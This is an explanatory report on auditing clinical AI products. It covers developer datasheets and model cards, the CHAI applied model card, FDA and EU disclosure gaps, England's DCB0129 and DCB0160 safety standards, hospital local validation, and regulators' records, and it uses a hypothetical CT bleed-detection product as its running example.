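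The developer's own test might not reveal this. If the team set aside a tenth of the scans for testing, about 14 would show bleeding in this age group. Even if the product detected the bleeding in all 14, the 95% confidence interval would include miss rates of up to 23%. A hospital with many very old patients should therefore test the product on a larger set of its own scans. If it collected 100 scans with bleeding from this group and the product detected 85, the interval for sensitivity would run from about 76% to 91%.

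Other entries suggest further tests. Confused patients often cannot lie still after a head injury, so a product developed without blurred scans may do badly on these patients, who are likely to have a bleed. Because nobody recorded how thick the bleeds were, the developer probably did not measure how well the product finds thin ones. These predictions may be wrong, since a model sometimes performs well on patients it has rarely seen, but an auditor can use them to decide which groups to label first.

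A datasheet can also be wrong. Raji and colleagues filled one in for a hypothetical smile detector, using published statistics for a collection of celebrity photographs. The statistics show that only 22.1% of the people were over 46, which is a useful warning. They also list 85.8% as darker-skinned and 14.2% as lighter-skinned, but these two figures are probably swapped. An auditor who relied on them would worry about the wrong group. Looking at a hundred of the photographs would expose the mistake.

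### Development: the path of the data, the model and the tests

The data flow diagram records every conversion and every discarded scan, which helps an auditor interpret the accuracy figures. Suppose a hospital has 100 scans that show bleeding. The software discards seven because the image slices are too thick, and the model flags 88 of the other 93. The developer could report a sensitivity of 95% for the scans the model processed, although the product flagged only 88% of all the scans with bleeding.

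A model card is a short summary of the model and its performance. According to Raji and colleagues, it should cover how the developers built the model, what they assumed, what they tested it on and how it behaves for different groups of people. Liu and colleagues accept a simpler card for an audit, as long as it gives at least the model's design, its version and the names of its developers. If the product has had several versions, they also want a record of what changed between them.

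US law also requires device makers to keep a design history file, which is much longer and runs from the first requirements through reviews and tests to later changes. Since February 2026, US rules have followed the international quality standard ISO 13485, which uses the name "design and development file". The file for the CT product would contain the requirement to process a scan within two minutes, the test that confirmed the product met it, and the record of the meeting where the team chose the operating point.

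The dates in this file can show an auditor whether the team chose the operating point after seeing the results of the final test. If it did, those results may be too optimistic, as with the new Stanford setting in the hip fracture audit. An auditor can't tell this from a published accuracy figure, and an outside auditor can seldom check the dates because the file normally stays with the company and its inspectors.

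Test reports give the details behind the accuracy figures: the software version, the test scans, the reference standard, the pass mark the developer had set, and the errors. An auditor should ask for the results scan by scan, because performance in a new subgroup cannot be calculated from overall figures. Liu and colleagues would also collect user interviews and surveys from earlier evaluations, which may describe problems that accuracy tests do not measure.

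### Release: evidence, instructions and surveillance

Before selling the CT product in the EU, the developer writes a clinical evaluation, which assesses the evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended. For software, it normally has to address whether finding a bleed sooner matters to patients, whether the software recognises bleeding correctly on stored scans, and whether it works for the intended patients when radiologists use it. Developers often have the most evidence for the second. An auditor should check whether the studies concern the current version, an earlier one, or a similar product from another company.

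The developer writes instructions for use so that the hospital can install and run the product safely. *Guiding AI in radiology*, by the European Society of Radiology, summarises what the EU's AI Act requires in these instructions for high-risk products, including performance, known limitations, maintenance and how people should oversee the software. The society suggests that developers put the key points in a model card, along with the age, gender, ethnicity and other illnesses of the patients in the training data. Existing EU device law is less specific, and *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a 2026 review, reports proposals to amend it to require that users be told about the training data, the risks and any changes to the algorithm.

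An auditor can compare the instructions with what staff do. If the CT product's manual requires slices no thicker than 5 mm and the night team uses thicker ones, the hospital may be able to prevent errors on those scans without changing the model.

The post-market surveillance plan sets out which data the developer will collect after the sale, how often it will analyse them and what would make it act. For the CT product, a plan based only on complaints would be weak, because a radiologist who finds bleeding on an unflagged scan will treat the patient and may never tell the company. A better plan would compare a monthly sample of the product's results with the radiologists' reports. A developer that expects to retrain the model may also prepare a change control plan.

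In the EU, the developer combines most of these documents into the technical documentation, which the notified body assesses. *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* explains that the AI Act adds a description of the training, validation and test data to this documentation. This will give notified bodies something close to a datasheet, but the Act does not require the developer to publish it.

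### The applied model card of the Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US public-private partnership, has designed a standard model card for health care that covers intended use, performance, risks, security and fairness. CHAI's chief executive compares the card to a nutrition label in Becker's Hospital Review's *The organization rolling out AI ‘nutrition labels’ for healthcare*. CHAI presented the first completed card in October 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*.

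That card, Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)*, describes a real product that does much the same job as the hypothetical CT product. The table lists some of the card's entries and a question to ask about each.

| Field | Aidoc's entry | What a hospital could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Flags suspected bleeding for trained specialists, in patients aged 18 or over | Will anyone here use it to rule out bleeding? |
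| Input | CT without contrast, from a scanner with at least 64 slices | Do all our scanners qualify? |
| Development data | More than 10,000 scans from several world regions, 2015–2022; exact size proprietary | How many patients were over 85? |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity 96.15%, specificity 94.83%, on 220 cases from five US sites | What kinds of bleed did it miss? |
| Fairness | No significant difference by age, gender or location; race data unavailable | How many bleeds were there in each group? |
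| Known biases | "None" | Which biases did the company look for? |

The accuracy figures imply that 104 of the 220 scans showed bleeding and that the software missed four of them. It also flagged six of the 116 scans without bleeding. With so few errors, the test could hardly have found a difference between groups. Even if women had half of the bleeds and all four of the missed ones, a standard statistical test (Fisher's exact test) would give a p-value of 0.12, which is not significant. So the entry "None" means that the company knows of no bias, but the test behind it could have overlooked a large one.

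A hospital can also use the card to estimate how often the product's alerts will be false there. In the test, 94% of flagged scans showed bleeding, because nearly half of all the scans did. If only 10% of a hospital's scans show bleeding and the product performs equally well there, about 67% of the alerts will be correct.

For further warnings, the card refers readers to a user guide, which Aidoc provides through its online user community. The company also describes a surveillance plan and a team that monitors, among other things, whether alerts are correct and what proportion of scans are flagged. The card doesn't include the monitoring results, which a hospital would need to judge how the product performs in everyday use.

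#### How widely hospitals and developers use the card

CHAI announced a public registry of model cards in February 2025. Healthcare Dive reported that developers can upload a card for free without being CHAI members. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* lists 36 supporting organisations, including Kaiser Permanente and the Cleveland Clinic, and still describes the template as a draft. CHAI designed the card to help developers meet a US federal disclosure rule, which the government later moved to repeal.

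There are signs of wider adoption. CHAI (2026) reported that HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, uses the card in its guide to AI transparency. CHAI's *Who we are* lists 218 health systems as members. But neither fact shows how many hospitals ask for the card before buying a product. The number of purchases in which a hospital used one would be better evidence.

In CHAI's *Case Study* (2026), fifteen health systems reported spending two weeks to two months evaluating a single AI product, largely because documents were missing and they had to keep asking the vendor for more. They asked similar questions, so one card from the developer could replace many separate answers. Participants found that the card covered much of the descriptive information they needed, but they also wanted to know about continuous monitoring and how the company handles incidents. CHAI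 has an interest in promoting its card, and the case study does not measure how much time hospitals saved by using it.

CHAI does not use the registry to certify products. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* describes software that checks whether each card is complete, with a person reviewing the ones it flags. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) launched a similar library, ATLAS, in November 2025. It held more than 230 model and dataset cards by the time of AuntMinnie's *RSNA expands ATLAS platform*, including cards for research models as well as products. RSNA checks that each card has the right format and working links. A card with an inaccurate sensitivity figure could pass either organization's check.

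### How much do developers publish?

Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, measured how much the public could find out about 14 AI products for radiology on the European market, all in class IIb (medium-to-high risk). In January 2023, they searched the companies' websites, the EU device database Eudamed and open-access papers with at least one author from the company. They then scored each product on 55 questions, giving one point for full information and half a point for partial information.

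The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. The table shows how many products had at least partial information on some of the questions.

| Information | Products, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| What goes into the software and what comes out | 14 |
| Accuracy results | 10 |
| Comparison with human experts | 8 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Performance in different demographic groups | 5 |
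| How the training data were labelled | 3 |
| Which scanners or devices produced the training data | 2 |
| Possible harm from wrong results | 1 |
| How the company monitors possible bias | 0 |

Annalise Enterprise, the chest X-ray product described earlier, came second with 56.4%. Much of the difference between products came from journal articles. Products with a paper scored at least 22.7%, and the four without one scored at most 11.8%. Eudamed added little because it listed only four of the products, and none of the entries described how the company had designed or tested the software.

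These scores are rough because one researcher assigned all of them, spent at most ten minutes on each company's website and gave every question the same weight. Still, a hospital employee making a first shortlist would probably not search for longer. A high score does not mean the information is correct, and the companies may have told buyers and notified bodies much more than they published.

The data are also old, but more recent work suggests that the problem remains. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026) had to rely on companies' answers and public material to find out what products could do. The paper reports that Eudamed was not yet filled and lacked details of how companies had tested their products, and it recommends the FDA's public database as a better model.

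The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it clears, but many summaries contain little information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. The summaries gave no demographic information for 95.5% of the devices, no assessment of bias for 91.3% and no sample size for 53.3%. The median sample size among the rest was 300. Only 24% of the summaries gave a sensitivity. Some of the devices are whole scanners with an AI feature, so some of the missing information may concern hardware tests that need no demographic data.

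Lin and colleagues found that the share of devices with a bias assessment rose from 2.5% of those cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 onward, while the share with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that, for the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 15.5% of summaries gave race or ethnicity and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. A US hospital relying on these summaries would therefore often lack the figures needed for even the simple calculations done above for Aidoc's product.

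A product with no published studies may still have been studied. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers products that analyse images of the eye, found no public peer-reviewed evidence for a fifth of them. The reviewers point out that some manufacturers choose not to publish studies they have submitted to regulators. A hospital could get these studies by asking for them, if the manufacturer agrees.

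### Are trade secrets a good reason not to disclose?

Developers object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. A company may spend years collecting scans and paying radiologists to label them. A competitor with the same data, or with the model's parameters, could build a similar product for much less. Contracts with hospitals may also forbid the company from sharing patients' scans.

Liu and colleagues reply that auditors can do most of their work without the developer's secrets. A datasheet can describe the data without disclosing them, and black-box access can largely replace access to the code. Liu and colleagues want developers to provide black-box access through a web page or programming interface.

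The European scores support the argument about datasheets. Fehr and colleagues found that Vara, a breast screening product, and Annalise Enterprise had disclosed 84% and 78% of the items on how the algorithm was developed. Seven of the other products had no public information about their training data. Two companies published this much and still sell their products, so a need for secrecy is a poor explanation for leaving out patients' ages. Cost and habit may matter more. When Nabla, which makes clinical AI software, filled in CHAI's card, its head of information security found that much of the information already existed but "just wasn't formal".

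The objection is stronger for details, because a full datasheet could reveal which hospitals supply a company's data or how it labels scans cheaply. Aidoc treats even the exact size of its training sets as proprietary. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a summary, give buyers the details under a confidentiality agreement and let regulators inspect the data. The AI Act partly follows this approach by giving notified bodies access to the datasets where relevant and only as far as their work requires.

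Datasheets and test access also make up for each other's weaknesses. A hospital that can submit its own scans can measure accuracy, differences between groups and performance against its radiologists, but it cannot find out who labelled the training data. An auditor who read the CT product's datasheet could suspect that the product misses slow bleeds in very old patients, but would need test access to confirm it. Without the datasheet, the auditor might never think to test that group.

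Fehr and colleagues write that researchers and outside auditors need the training data itself to check for bias quantitatively. That is hard to reconcile with their decision to drop a survey question about access to the data because they did not consider such access necessary for trustworthy AI.

Access for testing depends on the developer's cooperation. The review of eye-imaging products mentions three studies in which researchers wanted to compare several products on the same images, but several manufacturers did not take part, in some cases because they never replied. Even a developer that cooperates can weaken later tests by training the product's next version on the submitted scans, because the hospital's test cases would then be part of the training data. A hospital can prevent this by withholding some scans for later tests and by forbidding such training in the contract.

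## Which documents do hospitals and clinicians produce?

The developer's documents describe a product in general. The hospital has to find out how the product performs with its own scanners, staff and patients, and record what it decides. The table lists the hospital's documents in the order it would use them for the hypothetical CT product.

| Document | Example for the CT product | Who usually prepares it |
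|---|---|---|
| Intended impact statement | At night, radiologists open scans with bleeding within 15 minutes; they now take 50 | Head of radiology |
| Map of the clinical pathway | Every step from ordering the scan to phoning the doctor | Radiologists, radiographers and IT staff |
| Local validation report | Accuracy on the hospital's own past scans | Radiologists, with a statistician if there is one |
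| Approval record | Permitted patients, sites and version, with conditions | A safety or AI committee |
| Inventory of AI products | Version, location, owner and next review date | IT department |
| Monitoring reports | Number of alerts, missed bleeds and reading times | The product's named owner |
| Incident reports | What went wrong for a particular patient | Any member of staff |
| Decision to continue, restrict or withdraw | The choice, the reasons and the date | The committee that approved the product |

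Hospitals use different names for these documents and may combine several in one file.

### Before the product goes live

An intended impact statement needs a baseline. If the hospital never measured how long scans with bleeding waited before it installed the CT product, it cannot later show that the wait became shorter.

The pathway map should describe what staff do, which may differ from the written procedure. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026), a report on prescribing software by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), similarly advises hospitals to study medication processes as they work every day. For the CT product, the written procedure might require the radiologist to phone the doctor about a bleed, but at night a radiographer often makes the call. A safeguard that depends on the radiologist's call would then fail at night.

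Suppose the hospital runs the product on 400 past scans for its local validation report, and 60 of them show bleeding. The product flags 54 of the 60, a sensitivity of 90%, and wrongly flags 17 of the other 340, a specificity of 95%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 80% to 96%. This result would be compatible with a developer's reported sensitivity of 95%, but also with a product that misses one bleed in five.

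The report should state the software version, the operating point, the scanners and how staff chose the scans, so that someone can repeat the test after an update. It should also list each of the six missed bleeds for the error analysis. A comparison with the hospital's own radiologists would help, but Liu and colleagues note that hospitals rarely monitor how accurate clinicians are at a particular task. The UK's screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease are exceptions.

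The committee states in the approval record who may use the product, for which patients, and which remaining risks it accepts. It might approve the CT product only for adults at the main site, on condition that a radiologist reads every scan within 60 minutes. The record should also name the person who can switch the product off at night and include any hard stop threshold the hospital has agreed with the developer.

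### While the product is in use

A hospital needs an inventory of its AI tools so that, if a developer announces a fault in version 3.1, staff can find out which departments run that version. The inventory should include tools that staff use without a formal purchase and AI features that suppliers add to existing software. Such use is common. In Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the head of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, says more than 80% of physicians use AI at work.

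Monitoring reports compare performance in use with the validation report and the intended impact. They should also record what staff did about any change. A chart that shows a three-month fall in sensitivity, with no recorded response, is evidence of a problem with the hospital's oversight as well as with the product.

Incident reports describe individual events. In England, staff enter them in the hospital's own system, which passes them to a national service called Learn From Patient Safety Events. HSSIB explains that the service covers any problem with digital technology, including AI, that affects or could affect clinical decisions or care. If the software is a medical device, staff can also report the problem to the UK regulator through its Yellow Card scheme.

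The hospital should check for causes it can control before attributing an error to the model. Liu and colleagues warn that people who understand AI poorly may attribute every error to the algorithm's design, even when the input or the way staff used the output caused it.

The committee then decides whether to continue, restrict or withdraw the product. A decision to continue needs a written reason as much as a withdrawal does. Suppose the product misses two thin bleeds in a month, and radiologists find both within 60 minutes. The committee could reasonably keep the product in use, but a later auditor should be able to see that the committee knew about the misses and relied on the 60-minute limit.

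### What does an individual clinician record?

Clinicians record what they saw and did for each patient. The hospital signs documents about matters no single clinician can check, such as whether the product works on all the hospital's scanners.

| Event | What the clinician records | What the organisation does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The product flagged the scan, but the radiologist found no bleeding | Counts overrides and checks a sample against the final diagnosis |
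| Suspected error | The scan, the time, the output and what seemed wrong | Investigates and informs the developer |
| Near miss | A bleed on an unflagged scan, found before the patient came to harm | Reports it and checks whether the safeguard would work again |
| AI use in a patient's notes | That software drafted the text and the clinician corrected it | Sets the rule for when staff must note AI use |

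To find out whether the product was right, the hospital needs to compare a sample of both overrides and agreements with later scans or diagnoses. A clinician may be wrong to override the product, and a radiologist who trusts the software may agree with it after looking less carefully at an unflagged scan.

Staff also leave many problems unreported. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which staff lacked time to report them, feared the consequences or had grown used to working around software faults. A department may therefore have no incident reports because its product is safe or because staff don't report the problems they find.

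When AI writes clinical notes, the clinician's review is often the main safeguard. The American Medical Association warns in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that such software can introduce errors into the medical record, and that physicians need to understand the tool they are using. A hospital could count clinicians' corrections by keeping both the draft and the signed version of a sample of notes. It would still need someone to compare the signed notes with recordings of the visits to find the errors clinicians missed.

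#### The AMA's division of responsibility

In late 2026, the AMA published an issue brief on who should answer for harm from clinical AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the products. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to serve as the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is beyond their control.

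The CT product shows how this principle might work. Suppose a patient is harmed after the product fails to flag a thin bleed. If the developer knew about this weakness and left it out of the instructions, the developer had the best chance to prevent the harm. If the instructions included a warning but the hospital set no maximum waiting time, the hospital had the best chance to prevent it. If a radiologist opened the scan promptly, saw the bleed and told nobody, the radiologist was at fault.

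When the clinician has the evidence and time to notice an error, developers can fairly reply that a physician always makes the final decision, since the intended use requires a radiologist to read every scan. That reply is weak for a scan that the product has left at the bottom of the queue, because the radiologist has not yet seen it. Although the AMA has an interest in limiting its members' liability and its brief does not bind courts, its principle gives hospitals a practical reason to keep their own records separate from the clinician's. Without a validation report or an approval record, the only signature on file may be the treating clinician's.

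### What part do patients have?

Patients don't normally write or sign any of these documents. Liu and colleagues want medical auditors to pay attention to patients' outcomes and perceptions, but they assign patients no task in the five stages of the audit.

Some hospitals offer patients information about AI. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large health network in New Jersey, tells patients they can ask their care team how AI may support their care. This helps patients who already suspect the hospital uses AI and feel able to ask. In England, NHS England's 2026 consultation on its safety standards asked how far patients and the public should be informed about, or involved in, keeping digital products safe.

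Patients could contribute evidence that staff lack. Someone who reads an AI-written summary of their appointment may notice an invented symptom that the doctor overlooked. Hospitals could let patients report such errors through the existing complaints or incident system. They could also include a patient representative when they write the intended impact statement, since a patient might care more about how long it takes to learn the result than about the radiologist's reading time.

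### England's paired safety standards

England has one standard for developers of health IT systems, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that use them, DCB0160. Both were published by the Data Coordination Board (DCB). They cover software whether or not it is a medical device, so they can apply to an AI note-writing tool as well as to the CT product.

Both standards require the same main records:

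- The clinical risk management plan describes how the organisation will find and control risks.
- The hazard log lists each hazard, its possible effect on patients, the controls and the remaining risk.
- The clinical safety case argues from evidence that the system is safe enough to use.
- The clinical safety case report summarises that argument for a particular release or installation.

The developer and the hospital each have a clinical safety officer who oversees this work. The officer must be a registered health or care professional with training in digital safety. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's tasks may include running workshops to identify hazards, judging the evidence that the controls work, and reviewing the safety case report. The officer also gives clinical sign-off, but senior management remains accountable for the systems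 the organisation uses.

The two standards work as a pair because a developer's control may depend on the hospital. For example, the CT product's developer relies on the queue's 60-minute rule, so the hospital has to check that its queue software can apply it. The hospital also has to add hazards the developer could not assess, such as a network update that stops the product overnight. Staff might then believe that an unflagged scan is probably clear when the product never processed it. The hospital could add a warning to the queue screen and have a radiographer phone the radiologist about every head scan until the product works again.

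A developer can use one DCB0129 safety case for every buyer, but each hospital needs its own under DCB0160. The developer can reuse much of its ISO 14971 risk file for the DCB0129 case. According to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the main differences are that DCB0129 covers only clinical risks to patients, while ISO 14971 also covers risks to users and the environment, and that DCB0129 requires a clinical safety officer.

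#### Are the standards legally binding?

The legal duty to follow the standards is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, though official pages and researchers often use it. NHS England published the standards under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which originally required health bodies to "have regard to" such standards, meaning they had to take them into account but didn't have to follow them in every case.

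NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that Parliament has since strengthened the Act. An amendment in force since 7 July 2025 changed the duty to "must comply". Another, in force since 5 February 2026, allows the duty to cover IT suppliers. But the current versions of the two standards date from 2018, and health bodies still need only "have regard" to them. NHS England expects future versions to use the stronger powers.

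Contracts provide some enforcement in the meantime. HSSIB notes that the NHS Standard Contract requires compliance with both standards, and NHS buyers are supposed to check for DCB0129 compliance before buying a product. A developer without a safety case can therefore lose a sale even where no law directly requires it to have one.

#### The revision

NHS England ran a public consultation on revising the standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It had already held 11 focus groups with developers, care organisations and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and all identified gaps, including in AI governance, interactions between complex systems and modern software development. They also thought the current arrangements for ensuring compliance were insufficient.

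In the consultation, NHS England asked whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements, whether the guidance should extend to AI, and what to do about old systems that never had a safety case. It also asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices. Excluding devices would spare developers some duplicate paperwork. But if NHS England also removed them from DCB0160, hospitals would no longer need a safety case for how they use the CT product, and device law does not replace that local assessment. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses with its proposed approach.

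### How many NHS organisations comply?

In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many digital products each used and how many of those had a safety case report under each standard. Of the 204 that replied, 178 gave a total number of products, and these totals added up to 14,747 installations. A product that ten hospitals used counted ten times, because each hospital needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

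| Safety case reports | Share of installations |
|---|---|
| Both DCB0129 and DCB0160 | 17.3% |
| DCB0129 only | 8.7% |
| DCB0160 only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares total slightly more than 100% because different organisations answered different questions. The researchers' headline figure of more than 10,000 products without any documented assurance is an extrapolation. Organisations directly reported 5,982, and the researchers applied the resulting percentage to all installations.

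The median organisation had both reports for 25.6% of its products, a higher share than for all installations together. The mean was 34.7%, twice the overall share, which implies that organisations with many products had documented a smaller proportion of them. Thirteen organisations had both reports for every product they used, and the largest of these had 50 products. Sixteen had both reports for none of their products.

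These figures should be read with care because the organisations counted differently. Some large trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals) reported three products and others more than 1,000. One counted only its five core record systems. An organisation that omits most of its software can appear more compliant than one with a complete inventory. Some could not answer. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) reported 30 systems but held no validated data on how many had both safety case reports. Tavistock and Portman's *Clinical safety of health IT systems* lists five systems in use and says that one then being deployed would have both.

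The study also covers all digital products and does not give a separate figure for AI. Many of the undocumented products may be old systems that have run for years without known harm, and a missing report does not mean a product is dangerous. The researchers did not assess the quality of existing reports, so some may be barely edited templates. Two of the four researchers have commercial interests in clinical safety services and could benefit from greater demand for safety cases. Even so, the data came from the organisations themselves, and the gap is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

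#### Why compliance is low

A follow-up analysis in August 2026 covered staffing and the organisations' written comments. According to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent clinical safety officers. The earlier study found an average of 107 products per trust. That is about 82 products per full-time officer, or fewer than three working days a year per product. The actual time is probably less, because many officers do the job alongside other duties. Their training typically lasts only 9 to 12 hours.

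The researchers identified four causes that reinforce each other: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective checks, and treatment of the safety officer's role as an extra task. According to comments in the original study, for example, one organisation did not ask for DCB0129 when buying software because it assumed suppliers would provide it anyway, and it did not record whether they had. Another reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when they were being developed further.

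Nobody outside the hospital routinely checks compliance. HSSIB's investigation of electronic prescribing found no national oversight or enforcement of either standard, and some trusts lacked the skills to assess suppliers' compliance. HSSIB recommended that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers in England, consider DCB0160 compliance for prescribing software in its assessments. The follow-up study calls for the commission to regulate compliance for digital products generally. Inspections would give trusts a stronger reason to fill in the missing records, but without more safety officers, trusts could resort to template safety cases to pass them.

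### The Joint Commission guidance and what followed it

The United States has no national equivalent of the paired standards. The closest thing hospitals have to common expectations is the guidance that the Joint Commission and CHAI issued together on 17 September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* describes its seven elements of responsible use, which cover governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety-event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

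Several elements of the guidance call for documents from the table at the start of this section. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarises the guidance as recommending that hospitals ask vendors for model cards and data on bias, test products on local data, audit them regularly for bias, and give staff guidance on each tool. Hospitals should also add AI incidents to their existing safety reporting systems and send confidential reports, without patients' identities, to independent bodies. If many hospitals did this, those bodies could notice a product failing in the same way at several sites.

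The guidance is voluntary and non-binding, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues. In June 2026, CHAI released governance playbooks, developed with more than 100 health care organisations, which set out basic controls for areas such as AI policy, risk assessment and supplier management. A week later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification that builds on the 2025 guidance, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Hospitals can apply even if the Joint Commission does not accredit them, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*.

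Hackensack Meridian Health announced in July 2026 that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. The assessment covers how the organisation governs, monitors and explains its use of AI. Like ISO/IEC 42001 certification, it does not validate individual products. The programme is too new to tell whether certified hospitals find more faults or harm fewer patients than others.

### How many hospitals test products on their own data?

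*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, Health Affairs, 2025) provides the best-known US figures, based on a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Of the hospitals surveyed, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy using data from their own health system, and 44% had done the same for bias.

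Out of 1,000 such hospitals, about 650 would use predictive models. Roughly 400 would report testing them locally for accuracy and 290 for bias, so about 250 would use models without reporting a local accuracy test. Of the hospitals using models, 79% had models from the supplier of their electronic patient records. The experience with Epic's sepsis model shows why the supplier's figures cannot replace a local test.

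The hospitals reported on themselves, and the percentages don't measure how good their tests were. A hospital that checked one model on 50 patients and one that tested every model on thousands could both have reported a local evaluation. The answers are also three years old, and use of AI has spread since. They are still useful for comparing how many hospitals tested for accuracy with how many tested for bias. The difference has a practical explanation, because a hospital testing for bias needs reliable records of patients' characteristics and enough cases in each group. In the local validation of the CT product, a group that made up a tenth of the patients with bleeding would have only six cases, too few for a reliable comparison.

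#### Small and poorly funded hospitals

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or developed their own models. These are associations, but money and staff plausibly matter. A hospital that builds models already employs people who can test them, and a hospital in a large system can share the cost with the other members.

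Small hospitals also have too few cases, which hiring a statistician would not solve. A hospital that sees 20 patients with bleeding a month needs three months to collect the 60 scans for the CT product's validation. One that sees two a month would have to go back two and a half years, and might have replaced its scanner in that time.

Hospitals could share some of their safety documents and testing. Oskrochi and colleagues propose a central database of developers' DCB0129 reports, and a way for trusts to exchange their own DCB0160 assessments and warn each other of incidents. NHS England's consultation asked how to support smaller organisations and how to apply the standards when several organisations use similar technology. Hospitals with the same scanners could pool their test scans, and a regional team could read the developer's documents once for all of them.

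Each hospital would still have to do some of the work itself. The hip fracture network and the revised sepsis model both needed different operating points at different hospitals, so a shared accuracy figure could mislead a site with different equipment or patients. A small hospital could use the pooled report for its approval decision, run a modest test to catch gross failures, and then have someone check every unflagged scan for the first few months. It would also need to map its own care pathway, including who answers the phone at night, because other hospitals can't provide that information.

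## Which documents do regulators and outside assessors produce?

Regulators and outside assessors mostly examine the developer's evidence and procedures, or collect reports of harm. They seldom run the product on new cases, so their documents can help an auditor find known problems but rarely show how often the product is wrong.

| Document | Who writes it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
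| Authorisation summary | Usually the developer, sometimes the regulator | Yes in the US and Japan; rarely in the EU or UK |
| Inspection findings | The regulator's inspectors | Partly; the FDA publishes lists of citations |
| Warning letter | The FDA | Yes |
| Safety notice | The developer or the regulator | Yes |
| Product register | The regulator, from developers' entries | Usually, but with few details |
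| Adverse event report | Developers, hospitals, staff or patients | Yes in the US; European regulators mostly publish only safety notices |
| Assessment report | The notified body | No |
| Certificate | The notified body | Usually, but without the reasoning behind it |
| Accreditation decision | A private accreditor | The organisation's name, but not its file |

### What do official bodies write?

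Developers usually write the summaries that the FDA publishes. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI products authorised up to August 2024. They found a decision summary written by the FDA, giving its reasons, for only 46.

FDA inspectors list the problems they find at a company on Form 483. The agency may follow up on serious problems with a warning letter. FDA Law Blog's *The QMSR is Here* reports that risk management has become the most common subject of these citations under the quality rules that took effect in February 2026, accounting for more than a fifth of the total. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) covers 17 letters to companies making devices of all kinds. Eleven of the letters alleged faults in the quality system, and nine cited the procedure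 for correcting problems and preventing them from recurring.

Some letters concern software. The FDA cited Beta Bionics, which makes insulin-dosing software, over that same procedure and its reporting of adverse events, according to RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP, marketing authorization, and clinical trial violations*. Hogan Lovells' *Complying with FDA GMP rules for AI-enabled diagnostic devices* describes a letter to a company that sold an AI diagnostic product without authorisation and lacked much of the required quality system. An auditor who finds such a letter should ask how the company investigates complaints. The absence of a letter is little evidence of compliance, because the FDA sends so few.

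Safety notices describe a fault and what users should do about it. In Europe, developers issue field safety notices, which national regulators publish on their own websites. Ren and colleagues collected these notices from 18 countries and found 686 about the AI products in their study. After they removed duplicates, 179 remained, covering 39 products. A hospital that checks only its own country's website could miss a warning published elsewhere.

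Product registers show what is on the market. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which products use AI. The UK register gave no product names, and people could search it only by device type and manufacturer. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI products, but its criteria are unclear, and the paper questions whether some of the listed products belong there.

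The incident report section of Eudamed, the EU's database, was still only planned when Ong and colleagues checked it. Companies have had to register devices there since 28 May 2026, according to the industry guide *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026). More entries will help hospitals identify products but not judge them.

Professional bodies and companies have built their own directories to fill the gap. The American College of Radiology lists FDA-authorised radiology products, and the UK's Royal College of Radiologists records where hospitals use them. Ong and colleagues would prefer regulators to publish a minimum set of data for every approved product and to state what they have withheld. One author works for Hardian Health, which is developing a commercial search service for regulatory data, though the proposal would make such services less necessary.

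#### Notified bodies

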